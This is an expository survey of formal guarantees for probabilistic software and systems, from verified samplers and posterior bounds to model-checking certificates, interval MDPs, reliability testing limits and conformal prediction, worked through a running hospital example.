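If each attempt to send a packet has a 1% chance of failing, a file of 1,000 packets with three attempts each has about a 0.1% chance of not being fully delivered. A proof can establish a formula for every file length, which exhaustively checking one finite model at a time can't do. But the proof assumes that the channel's failure rate is 1% and that failures are independent. If interference tends to wipe out three attempts in a row, the theorem does not apply.

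No tool can settle every such question, since deciding whether a randomized program stops with probability 1 is even harder than the halting problem. Formula size is a more common obstacle, because a program that examines $N$ array entries and may flip a coin at each can produce a formula with $2^N$ cases. Basgöze and colleagues store these formulas as decision diagrams that share repeated parts, and they remove branches that can never occur. In one example with a loop limit of 40, removing these branches cut a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. Their tool verified a network protocol with 25 participants, while earlier tools could handle only 5, although Caesar was still faster on many small problems. Caesar's users also have to trust its translation and Z3, which together are far larger than the kernel of a proof assistant.

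A verified program can also be wrong if its specification is too weak. A 2025 paper by Schröer, Haase and Katoen gives the example of a faulty sampler that should pick one of $n$ items uniformly as they stream past. The correct method replaces the current pick with the $i$-th item with probability $1/i$, but the faulty version uses $1/n$ each time. It still satisfies the specification that each item is picked with probability at most $1/n$. With ten items, it picks the last one 10% of the time and the first only 3.9%, and in 35% of runs it picks nothing. The specification also needed a lower bound. Caesar can hint at this problem by reporting that the upper bound would still hold if a single pass replaced the loop.

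### Samplers that follow the stated distribution

All these proofs assume that a coin flip in the code has the probability the program specifies. Errors in the code that turns raw random bits into draws from a given distribution can invalidate a proof that relies on it.

Differential privacy is a case where this matters a great deal. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients carry a gene variant. Someone who already knows the status of every patient except Maria could work hers out from the exact count, so the hospital adds random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $t$ and $t'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of outputs,

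$$\Pr[M(t)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(t')\in S].$$

One way to do this is to add discrete Laplace noise, which takes the whole-number value $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-|z|/s}$. Maria's record changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most $e^{1/s}$. With $s=2$, this bound is about 1.65.

This argument holds only if the noise follows the formula exactly. Many programs approximate real-valued noise with floating-point numbers, and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) notes that this approximation has led to serious privacy breaches. The paper's library, SampCert, uses integers and exact fractions instead. More than 12,000 lines of Lean proof cover both the privacy theory and the samplers for discrete Laplace and Gaussian noise.

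SampCert builds its samplers from four operations: returning a value, running one program after another, drawing a uniformly random byte, and looping. It uses random bytes to build uniform draws from any finite range, then biased coins, then a counter of coin flips, and it builds the Laplace sampler from these. The Laplace sampler uses a counter for the size of the noise and a fair coin for its sign. If it gets "minus zero", it starts again, because otherwise zero would come up twice as often as it should. The Gaussian sampler draws Laplace values and rejects some of them at random, so that the ones it keeps have the right distribution.

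The proof must establish the exact probability of every output, not just a bound. To do this, it cuts a loop off after $k$ passes and tracks the probability of one output as $k$ grows. Take a sampler that counts trials up to and including the first failure. It can return 7 only at the end of the seventh pass, so the probability of 7 is zero when $k$ is less than 7 and has its correct value for every larger $k$, starting at 7. Proving this for every output gives the loop's full distribution. A loop that has been cut short has total probability below 1, which SampCert allows during the proof. It requires a proof that the probabilities add up to 1 only at the end, which avoids rescaling them after every pass.

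Verification did not make the samplers slow. In a comparison of Python versions, SampCert's Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an implementation by the researchers who designed the algorithm. IBM's diffprivlib was faster for small amounts of noise, but it computes some parameters in floating point. SampCert's speed comes partly from switching between two Laplace algorithms depending on the amount of noise. Lean had checked that both produce the same distribution, so adding the switch required only superficial changes to the privacy proofs. Amazon Web Services uses the samplers in its differential privacy product, though in 2024 it had not deployed SampCert's verified database queries.

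The Lean proof still assumes that each random byte is independent of the others and equally likely to take any of its 256 values. When the program runs, the bytes come from */dev/urandom*, the operating system's random source, which no SampCert theorem covers. If that source returned the same byte every time, the theorems would still be true, but the noise would not protect anyone. The proof also assumes that the translation to running code is correct. One route adds 57 lines of trusted C++, while Amazon's goes through Dafny and Python. SampCert also does not yet rule out leaks through how long a sampler takes to run. These assumptions seem much safer than most assumptions about patients, because engineers can test a random source on as many bytes as they like and replace it if it fails.

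### Programs that condition on data

Statisticians also use random programs to describe how data might have arisen, and then ask what the observed data imply. The hospital's test can be written as a short program:

1. Make the patient sick with probability 0.01 and healthy otherwise.
2. If the patient is sick, flag them with probability 0.9. If healthy, flag them with probability 0.05.
3. Observe that the patient is flagged, discarding all other runs.

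The probability of disease before seeing the test result, here 1%, is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. The backward method needs one extra rule: for "observe", keep $X$ in states that match the observation and replace it by 0 in the others. The posterior expected value of $X$ is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{wp}[C](X)}{\mathrm{wp}[C](1)},$$

where the denominator is the probability that a run matches the observation (assuming that the program stops with probability 1).

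Let $X$ be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. We work backwards through the program. The observation step leaves 1 only for patients who are both sick and flagged. The test step turns this into 0.9 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and the first step gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The same steps starting from the constant 1 give 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585. The posterior probability that a flagged patient is sick is therefore 0.009/0.0585, or 15.4%.

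At 5% prevalence the same calculation gives 0.045/0.0925, or 48.6%. A proof that the inference is exact holds for both programs, so it cannot establish which prior is right. One could make the prevalence $\pi$ an input and prove that the posterior is $18\pi/(1+17\pi)$ for every $\pi$, but someone would still have to supply $\pi$. If doctors treat only patients whose risk exceeds 20%, they would treat the flagged patients under the 5% prior but not under the 1% prior.

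The denominator offers a partial check because it is the share of patients the test should flag, which is 5.85% at the lower prevalence and 9.25% at the higher. If the hospital finds that the test flags 9.25% of patients, that fits a prevalence of 5%. But it also fits a prevalence of 1% if the test clears only 91.6% of healthy patients instead of 95%, and the posterior would then be 9.7%, not 48.6%. The hospital can't determine which explanation is right from the flag rate alone, and verifying the inference more carefully won't help.

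### Guaranteed bounds on posteriors

Real models rarely allow such a short calculation, and loops make conditioning easy to get wrong even in small ones. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) starts with a puzzle. Someone throws a fair die until it shows a 6, and every throw is even. What is the expected number of throws? The answer is 1.5, which only 27% of respondents chose in a survey on a mathematician's blog. It is easy to answer 3, which would be right for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. With an ordinary die, a longer run is more likely to include an odd number, so the runs with only even numbers are mostly short.

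The simpler of their two methods follows the loop for a fixed number of passes, then considers the extreme cases for the runs that haven't finished. Suppose one wants the posterior probability that the first throw was the 6. After five passes, the runs that have finished without an odd throw have total probability 0.2490, of which 0.1667 finished on the first throw. The runs still going have probability 1/243, or about 0.0041. Counting them all against the event gives 0.1667/0.2531, and counting them all in favour gives 0.1708/0.2531. The true value must therefore lie between 65.9% and 67.5%, and it is two thirds. More passes make this range as narrow as one likes, provided that the program stops with probability 1.

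This doesn't bound an average such as the expected number of throws, because the tiny remaining probability could belong to enormous values. The second method looks for a bound that shrinks geometrically as the values grow. It uses a kind of loop invariant, which the software finds by numerical optimisation and then checks in exact arithmetic. The tool, Diabolo, places the expected number of throws between 1.499 and 1.501.

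Diabolo found geometric bounds for 37 of 43 test programs, each in at most three seconds. Of the other six, five have no such bound and one timed out. Most of the bounds on expected values were tight, but some were nearly useless, such as the bounds of 9.4 and about 685,000 for a three-dimensional random walk. The method also handles only discrete distributions and variables with non-negative whole values, so it can't analyze a model with normally distributed blood pressure.

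*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) introduced an earlier tool, GuBPI, which does accept continuous distributions. This generality makes it slower. GuBPI took 156 seconds on the die puzzle, while Zaiser and colleagues matched its bounds in under a millisecond. But GuBPI has exposed an error in the inference tool Pyro, whose samples for one program with a loop fell outside the guaranteed bounds because Pyro assumes, without documenting it, that every run makes the same number of random draws. Sampling methods rarely come with a guarantee about their error after a finite time, so checking them this way may be the most practical use of the bounds.

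Two papers from 2025 extend what one can prove about posteriors. In *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, Wang, Bai and colleagues bound the posterior probability that a program's whole run has some property, such as a variable keeping the same value throughout. *Bayesian Separation Logic* provides rules for proving properties of posteriors by hand and applies them to five programs, including a clustering model whose posterior is intractable.

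### Compiling a model into running code

A result about a model's source code may not hold for the running program unless the compiler preserves the model's probabilities. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) points out that the best-known verified compilers, including the C compiler CompCert, do not consider probabilities. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) presents a specialised compiler that does, for a simple functional language, with a correctness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Another, ProbCompCert, covers a fragment of Stan, a language for statistical models. It turns a model into code for its density, a function that gives the relative plausibility of different parameter values, and then passes this code to CompCert.

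A verified density can still lead to a poor estimate, because Stan's users normally pass it to a sampling algorithm that approaches the posterior only gradually and may stop too early.

*Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) presents Zar, which avoids this problem for discrete programs by compiling them into samplers with a correctness proof. If the hospital compiled its diagnostic program this way, each run would return "sick" with probability exactly 2/13, or about 15.4%, given fair random bits. The hospital could then estimate that probability by counting how often many runs return "sick". Hoeffding's inequality requires independence, which is far easier to defend for these runs than for patients because the program generates its own cases.

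## Model checking systems with random behaviour

A laboratory that sometimes loses blood samples has no code stating the probability of a loss, as a program would for its random choices, so a proof about the laboratory has to start from a model. Probabilistic model checking computes properties of such a model, covering everything the model could do, including runs of unlimited length. Engineers use it on wireless protocols, computer chips and maintenance plans, among other things.

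### Chains, choices and equations

Suppose a flagged patient's blood sample waits in a queue for the confirming test. Each day the laboratory loses the sample with probability 0.01, tests it with probability 0.09, and otherwise leaves it in the queue. This is a Markov chain, a model with states (here "queue", "lost" and "tested") in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The hospital wants to know whether the chance of ever losing the sample is below 12%. This chance is a reachability probability, the probability of ever getting from a starting state to a target state.

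Let $x$ be the chance that the laboratory ever loses a sample that is now in the queue. Either it loses the sample today, or the sample is still in the queue tomorrow and faces the same chance again, so

$$x = 0.01 + 0.9x.$$

The solution is $x=0.1$, so the answer to the hospital's question is yes.

Many systems also involve choices. Suppose staff can instead send the sample to an outside laboratory for the day. The courier loses it with probability 0.03, the outside laboratory tests it with probability 0.47, and with probability 0.5 it comes back untested. A model with states, choices and fixed probabilities for what follows each choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a rule for making the choices is a strategy. The highest risk under any strategy satisfies

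$$x=\max(0.01+0.9x,\; 0.03+0.5x),$$

which again gives 0.1. Replacing the maximum by a minimum gives 0.06, the risk if staff always use the courier. The courier is three times as likely to lose the sample on any given day, but the wait is so much shorter that the overall risk is lower.

For an MDP with many states there is one such equation per state. If $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, then

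$$x(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x(s')$$

for every state outside the target, and $x(s)=1$ in the target. Write $B(x)$ for the list of numbers that the right-hand sides produce from a list $x$. A solution is a fixed point of $B$, a list that $B$ leaves unchanged. There can be several. A tested sample stays tested, so its equation is $x=x$, which any number satisfies, and setting every state to 1 always solves the whole system. The true reachability probabilities are the smallest solution, in which a tested sample has a risk of 0.

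### Value iteration and interval iteration

For large models, model checkers usually approach the solution gradually. Value iteration starts with 0 for every state outside the target and applies $B$ repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, the value for the queue is the chance of losing the sample within $n$ days. These values are 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271 and so on, approaching 0.1.

The standard stopping rule ends the computation when a round changes the values by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, value iteration stops after 23 rounds and returns about 0.091. The error is about nine times the threshold, because many small additions were still to come. In a slower laboratory, where the daily chance of a loss is 0.0001 and the daily chance of a test is 0.0009, the true answer is still 0.1, but the first round adds only 0.0001, so value iteration stops there and returns 0.0001. No threshold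 is safe for every model. A computation that starts from zero also errs in the dangerous direction, because it underestimates the chance of failure.

Interval iteration fixes this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and comes down. The true value always lies between the two. In the example, the gap shrinks by a tenth each round. After 66 rounds it is below 0.001, and the answer is between 0.0999 and 0.1009. But the upper sequence can get stuck if the model allows a delay that changes nothing. Suppose staff may put the sample back in the refrigerator and decide again later. The equation for the highest risk then includes the option $x$ itself, so 1 is a solution and the upper sequence stays there. Model checkers therefore begin by merging any group of states in which some strategy could keep the system forever.

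A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention a published repair of value iteration whose pseudocode has an omission that matters on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration and proved it correct in Isabelle, from the mathematics of MDPs down to low-level code. Computers have to round most fractions, so the program rounds down when it computes a lower bound and up when it computes an upper bound. The theorem guarantees that the true probability lies between the two outputs whenever the program stops. It doesn't guarantee that the outputs will be close together despite rounding, but they came within one millionth of each other on all 49 benchmark instances. The program was about as fast as unverified versions.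 The code that reads the model, merges states and converts the model's fractions into rounded numbers is still unverified.

### Certificates for reachability

If developers verify a solver, they have to redo part of the proof whenever they improve it. The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and make it output a certificate. For an upper bound, the certificate is a list $x$ with one number per state, and the checker confirms that

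$$B(x)\le x$$

in every state. This is Park induction, the rule that also bounds loops in probabilistic programs, and it implies that every number in the list is at least as large as the true probability.

For the original queue, without the courier, the list that certifies the hospital's 12% limit assigns 0.12 to the queue, 1 to "lost" and 0 to "tested". The checker computes 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.118 for the queue and accepts the list because 0.118 is below 0.12. If the list assigned 0.08 to the queue, the checker would get 0.082 and reject the list because 0.082 is above 0.08. The check takes a single pass over the model and doesn't depend on how the numbers were found. With the courier available, the checker also computes 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.09, which is below 0.12 too, so the 12% limit holds whatever the staff choose.

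A certificate can be rejected even if all its bounds are true, because the check compares each state's bound with the bounds of the states that follow it. Suppose every sample spends a day in a "collected" state before it joins the queue. Then 0.1 for "collected" and 0.12 for the queue are both true upper bounds, but the check at "collected" fails because 0.12 is greater than 0.1.

As with loops, lower bounds need more than the reversed check $x\le B(x)$. A list with 1 in every state would pass that check and wrongly prove that the laboratory loses every sample. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, add a second list $r$ that bounds each state's distance from the target. In a Markov chain, $r$ must be at least one more than the smallest $r$ among the possible next states, and any state with a positive probability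 in $x$ must have a finite distance. The state of a tested sample leads only to itself, so its distance would have to be at least one more than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the distance is infinite and the probability must be 0. The value 0.08 then passes as a lower bound for the queue, since 0.082 is larger.

Delays that carry no risk also cause a problem for lower bounds on the highest risk under any strategy. With the refrigerator option, the false lower bound 0.5 passes the reversed check, because putting the sample back leaves the value at 0.5. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore count distances only along actions that don't lower the expected value. Ordinary queueing lowers the value to 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46, so it doesn't count, and the refrigerator never leads to the bad outcome. The distance is then infinite, so the checker rejects 0.5.

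Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that their certificates are sound, and used the proof to generate a checker that calculates with exact fractions. They also changed the model checker Storm to produce certificates, and checking those certificates exposed bugs in their new code. With a limit of 15 minutes per run, at least one of two algorithms produced a certificate that passed Storm's own exact check for 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Adding the verified checker roughly doubled run times, and some further instances ran out of time or memory.

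Rounding was the main cause of invalid certificates. Near the solution, $B(x)$ and $x$ are almost equal, so an error in the last digit can reverse the inequality. Standard interval iteration produced many certificates that failed this way. Rounding in the safe direction helped, as did moving only part of the way from $x$ to $B(x)$ in each round, which leaves some slack. With an exact algorithm, producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary solving, and with interval iteration it took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than ten million usually timed out.

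The team has not verified the step in which Storm translates a description in a modelling language into an explicit list of states and probabilities, or the code that exports and reads the files. If Storm translated the description incorrectly, the checker could accept a valid certificate for the wrong model.

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates that cover several requirements at once, such as serving every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01. The certificates also cover requirements about behaviour that never ends, such as returning to a safe state infinitely often. Engineers can extract from a certificate a small part of the model that is enough to determine whether the requirements are met, which helps them see why a design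 fails.

### A valid certificate for the wrong numbers

Suppose the laboratory actually loses a sample with probability 0.02 a day and tests it with probability 0.08. The equation becomes $x=0.02+0.9x$, and the chance of ever losing the sample is 20%, twice the earlier answer. The old certificate still passes the check against the old model, and every theorem about that model is still true. The certificate fails against the new model because 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.128, which exceeds 0.12, but the check can show this only if someone supplies the new numbers.

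In both models a sample leaves the queue with probability 0.1 a day and waits ten days on average, so a hospital manager who monitors only waiting times would not notice the change.

One response is to replace each uncertain probability by a range. In an interval MDP, which Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, define formally, every transition has a lower and an upper limit. An imagined opponent, called nature, picks the worst probabilities within the limits, subject to their adding up to 1. If the daily chance of a loss lies between 0.005 and 0.02 and the chance of staying in the queue is known to be 0.9, the highest possible risk satisfies

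$$x=\max_{0.005\le p\le 0.02}(p+0.9x).$$

The worst case is $p=0.02$, which gives a risk of 20%. The most favourable value, 0.005, gives 5%. The hospital can no longer prove that the risk is below 12%, but it can prove that it is at most 20%. The list with 0.2 for the queue certifies this bound, since 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the chance of staying were also uncertain, between 0.88 and 0.92, the worst case would rise to 0.02/0.08, or 25%.

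The ranges can come from records. Each day that a sample spends in the queue counts as one sample-day. If the laboratory lost 11 samples in 1,000 sample-days, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the daily chance of a loss runs from about 0.0055 to 0.0196, which rounds outwards to 0.005 and 0.02. A larger model needs many such intervals, all of them right at once. The allowed error is usually divided among them, because the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. For 99.9% confidence in a model with a million transitions, each interval can have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires only about 2.8 times as many observations per estimate as a single estimate at 99.9%. The bigger difficulty is that every action in every state needs its own observations. If nobody has ever used the courier, each of its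 probabilities gets the range from 0 to 1, so the worst case is certain loss, and a strategy that guards against the worst case will avoid the courier even if it is the better option.

Events that nobody has observed cause another problem. If no sample was contaminated in 1,000 sample-days, the 95% range for the probability of contamination runs from 0 to about 0.0037. Because the range includes 0, nature can decide whether the event is possible. Bahmani and colleagues show that, for questions about behaviour that never ends, this turns the analysis into a game against nature, which requires a more restrictive translation of the requirement. When the probability of every possible transition has a lower limit above 0, methods much closer to those for ordinary MDPs are enough. Their programs handled models of this easier kind for a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions.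 Getting such a model from data, however, usually requires assuming which events are possible.

### Tighter ranges from known structure

Separate ranges can be very pessimistic, because they allow each transition to take its worst value independently, even when they all share a cause. Suppose samples from a second clinic travel twice as far, which the hospital knows doubles their daily chance of loss. If the second clinic's data give a range of 0.016 to 0.03, the first clinic's rate must lie between 0.008 and 0.015, and the bound on its risk falls from 20% to 15%.

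*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) applies this idea to models in which many transition probabilities are known formulas in a few unknown quantities. In one benchmark, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and its position determines how much each channel matters. Each observed transition limits the possible combinations of the two reliabilities, and the method keeps only the combinations that satisfy every limit. The table gives 99.9% confidence bounds on the best strategy's performance, computed from the same 100,000 simulated runs. The separate ranges already pool data from transitions with identical formulas.

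| Benchmark (smallest version) | Separate ranges | Ranges linked by the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, probability of success | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Mars rover, probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game, expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

For the rover, the linked ranges guaranteed a success probability of almost 49%, while separate ranges could not guarantee any chance of success. Linking the ranges increased the computation time only from 92 to 115 seconds.

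The formulas are a new premise, but the data can sometimes refute them. If the second clinic's range were 0.05 to 0.07, the formulas would put the first clinic's rate between 0.025 and 0.035, which is entirely outside the range from its own data. At the 99.9% confidence level, such a conflict has probability at most 0.1% if the formulas are right, so it is strong evidence that the doubling rule is wrong. The hospital can then go back to separate ranges. But data that fit the formulas don't prove them, since wide ranges are compatible with many wrong formulas.

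Independence between components can also reduce the amount of data needed. If ten machines may each fail overnight, the next morning has 1,024 possible combinations, but there are only ten failure probabilities to learn if the machines fail independently given their current states. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, use this to obtain guarantees with 99.99% confidence. On an aircraft benchmark, their method needed 60,000 runs to match the guarantee that ordinary learning reached after a million. The method assumes that we already know which components are independent. If a power cut could stop all ten machines at once, this assumption would be false, and the learned probability ranges could exclude the true model.

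### Simulating instead of solving

Statistical model checking runs a model many times with random numbers and counts how often an event occurs. For the queue, each run follows one sample until the laboratory loses or tests it, which takes ten simulated days on average. The share of runs that end in a loss estimates the probability of a loss. The memory required barely depends on the number of states, so the method works even for models that have too many states to list and that no solver could handle.

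The result is guaranteed only to within a margin of error, at a chosen confidence level. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval never needs more than 9,701 runs, about half of the 18,445 that Hoeffding's inequality requires. A margin of 0.01 is of little use, though, for checking that the probability of failure is below one in a million.

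Recomputing the interval after each run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough can give a badly wrong estimate with the textbook bell-curve interval. If the first simulated sample gets tested, which happens 90% of the time, the estimated variation is zero, the interval has no width, and the simulation stops with an estimated risk of 0%. Requiring a minimum number of runs makes the problem less extreme but doesn't remove it, because the results that happen to produce a narrow interval also tend to be off in a particular direction. Even the Clopper–Pearson interval loses its guarantee when used this way. A sound alternative is to fix the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that only 2 of 10 tools used a provably sound method when the user specifies the margin and the tool decides how many runs to do.

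Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities, because a rare event can dominate them. Budde and colleagues tested a model in which most of the average came from an event so rare that 500 runs would usually miss it. The textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. No method can give a sound upper limit on an average from runs without some limit on how large the values can get. A sound lower limit is still possible for values that can't be negative.

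Simulating an MDP also requires a rule for making its choices. If the simulator picks between the queue and the courier at random each day, the chance of ever losing the sample is 0.02/0.3, or 6.7%. The worst case is 10% and the best case is 6%, but more runs will only estimate the 6.7% more precisely.

### Independence and fixed probabilities

Simulated runs are independent if the random number generator works, but hospital records may not be. If all 11 lost samples were in one refrigerator during a power cut, the 1,000 sample-days contain one accident, not 11, and the range from 0.005 to 0.02 has no basis. The interval MDP built from that range then has no basis either, even if the solver has been carefully verified.

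Learning the ranges from data also requires the daily chance of a loss to have stayed the same while the laboratory collected the data. Afterwards, the model allows the chance to differ from day to day, so the 20% bound still holds if the loss rate drifts within its range. The data do not show that the rate will stay within that range after the laboratory changes its courier or its staff.

Sometimes the probabilities differ from one system to another. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, assume that each system's probabilities are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Suppose a regulator picks 100 laboratories at random, knows the probabilities for each, and finds that all 100 keep the risk of loss below 12%. If 97% or fewer of the laboratories in the population met that limit, the chance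 of all 100 passing would be below 5%. So the regulator can claim with 95% confidence that more than 97% of them meet it. The claim doesn't cover a new kind of laboratory outside that population.

All of these models also assume that the next step depends only on the current state. Suppose half of the samples are routine and leave the queue with probability 1/2 a day, while the other half need a specialist and leave with probability 1/18. The average wait is still ten days, so pooled records again give a daily chance of leaving of 0.1. The model then gives a chance of $0.9^{30}$, or 4.2%, that a sample is still in the queue after 30 days. The true chance is 9.0%, because a sample that has already waited three weeks almost certainly needs a specialist. More records would narrow the range around 0.1 without reducing this error, and simulating the model would reproduce it. To fix it, the modeller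 has to split the queue into two states, one for each kind of sample.

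## Guarantees computed from a finite sample

Some guarantees use no model of the system, which avoids the risk of a wrongly structured one. Someone runs the finished system on cases with known answers, and a theorem converts the results into a bound on its performance on new cases. The remaining premise is usually that the old and new cases are i.i.d., and sometimes only that they are exchangeable.

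### When every test case succeeds

Suppose the hospital tests a diagnostic program on 300 held-out patients, whose records nobody used to build it, and the program diagnoses all of them correctly. Its true error rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

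The 3 is a rounded value of $\ln 20$. After 300 cases without an error, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 error-free cases for the same claim, because it allows for the much larger chance variation of a program that errs about half the time. A single error in the sample would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$. (The laboratory's range for contamination ended at 0.0037 after 1,000 clean sample-days, not at 0.003, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

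The bound applies only to the version that the hospital tested. If the developers find an error, fix it and run the new version on the same 300 patients, a perfect score means much less, because they have now used those patients to build the program. (Generalisation bounds, some of which researchers have checked by machine, do work with training data, but they have to allow for every program that the training could have produced.)

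### Failures too rare to observe

Testing a diagnostic program on 300 or even 30,000 patients is feasible, but flight-control software needs far more testing. The most frequently quoted requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that even this rate leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating the required rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

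Even testing many copies of a system at once takes too long to verify very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. To distinguish it reliably from a system ten times worse, engineers would have to keep testing until the third failure. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, that would take an expected 342 years.

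Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then $t$ failure-free hours justify only even odds of another $t$ hours without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe that the system will meet the target before the test begins.

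The obvious shortcuts rely on premises that are just as hard to test. One is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs and calculated how many bugs programmers would have to remove from each. Even if the trend held, the last of those bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to show up, depending on the program.

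Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one run in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testing also can't establish that a better set of versions is independent. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once per 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times the rate expected under independence, but a century of testing would probably produce no joint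 failures.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are an exception, because the testing required depends on the number of representative inputs, not the number of hours. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

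Proof may also give confidence, but in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs could not yet give practically complete assurance for any application. Verified kernels and compilers have made that judgement look too pessimistic for software with a precise specification, but a diagnostic program's error rate still has to come from data. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, repeats that testing can't demonstrate the level of safety that avionics require. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that even expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out wrong.

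### Split conformal prediction

An error bound leaves the program's outputs as they are. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s, changes them. For each patient it produces a set of possible diagnoses, and it guarantees the probability that the set contains the true one, known as the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, as a recipe that works with any model:

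1. Train the model, and set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in the training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model does badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
3. Choose an error level $\alpha$, sort the scores, and let the threshold $q$ be the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
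4. For a new patient, output every diagnosis whose score would be at most $q$.

Suppose the hospital has 99 calibration cases and accepts a 10% error level. Since 0.9 × 100 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 22% for bronchitis, 12% for heart failure and 6% for asthma, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

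The proof that such sets have 90% coverage uses the 99 calibration scores and the new patient's score for the true diagnosis, which is not yet known. If the patients are exchangeable, so are these 100 scores, because the same fixed formula produces each of them. Reordering the patients then doesn't change any probabilities, so if no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

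If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it. The 90th smallest calibration score is then above it, and the set includes the true diagnosis. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold does too and the set misses the true diagnosis. The coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. For general $n$ and $\alpha$, the same argument gives

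$$P(\text{the set contains the truth})=\frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties between scores can only increase the coverage.

This argument doesn't require a good model. A bad model produces larger sets, and if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random selection of about 90% of all diagnoses, which is valid but useless. But the model has to stay fixed. Suppose the hospital calibrates two models on the same 99 patients and keeps the one with the smaller errors on them. The choice depends on the calibration patients but not on the new one, so the 100 scores are no longer exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that the guarantee is lost.

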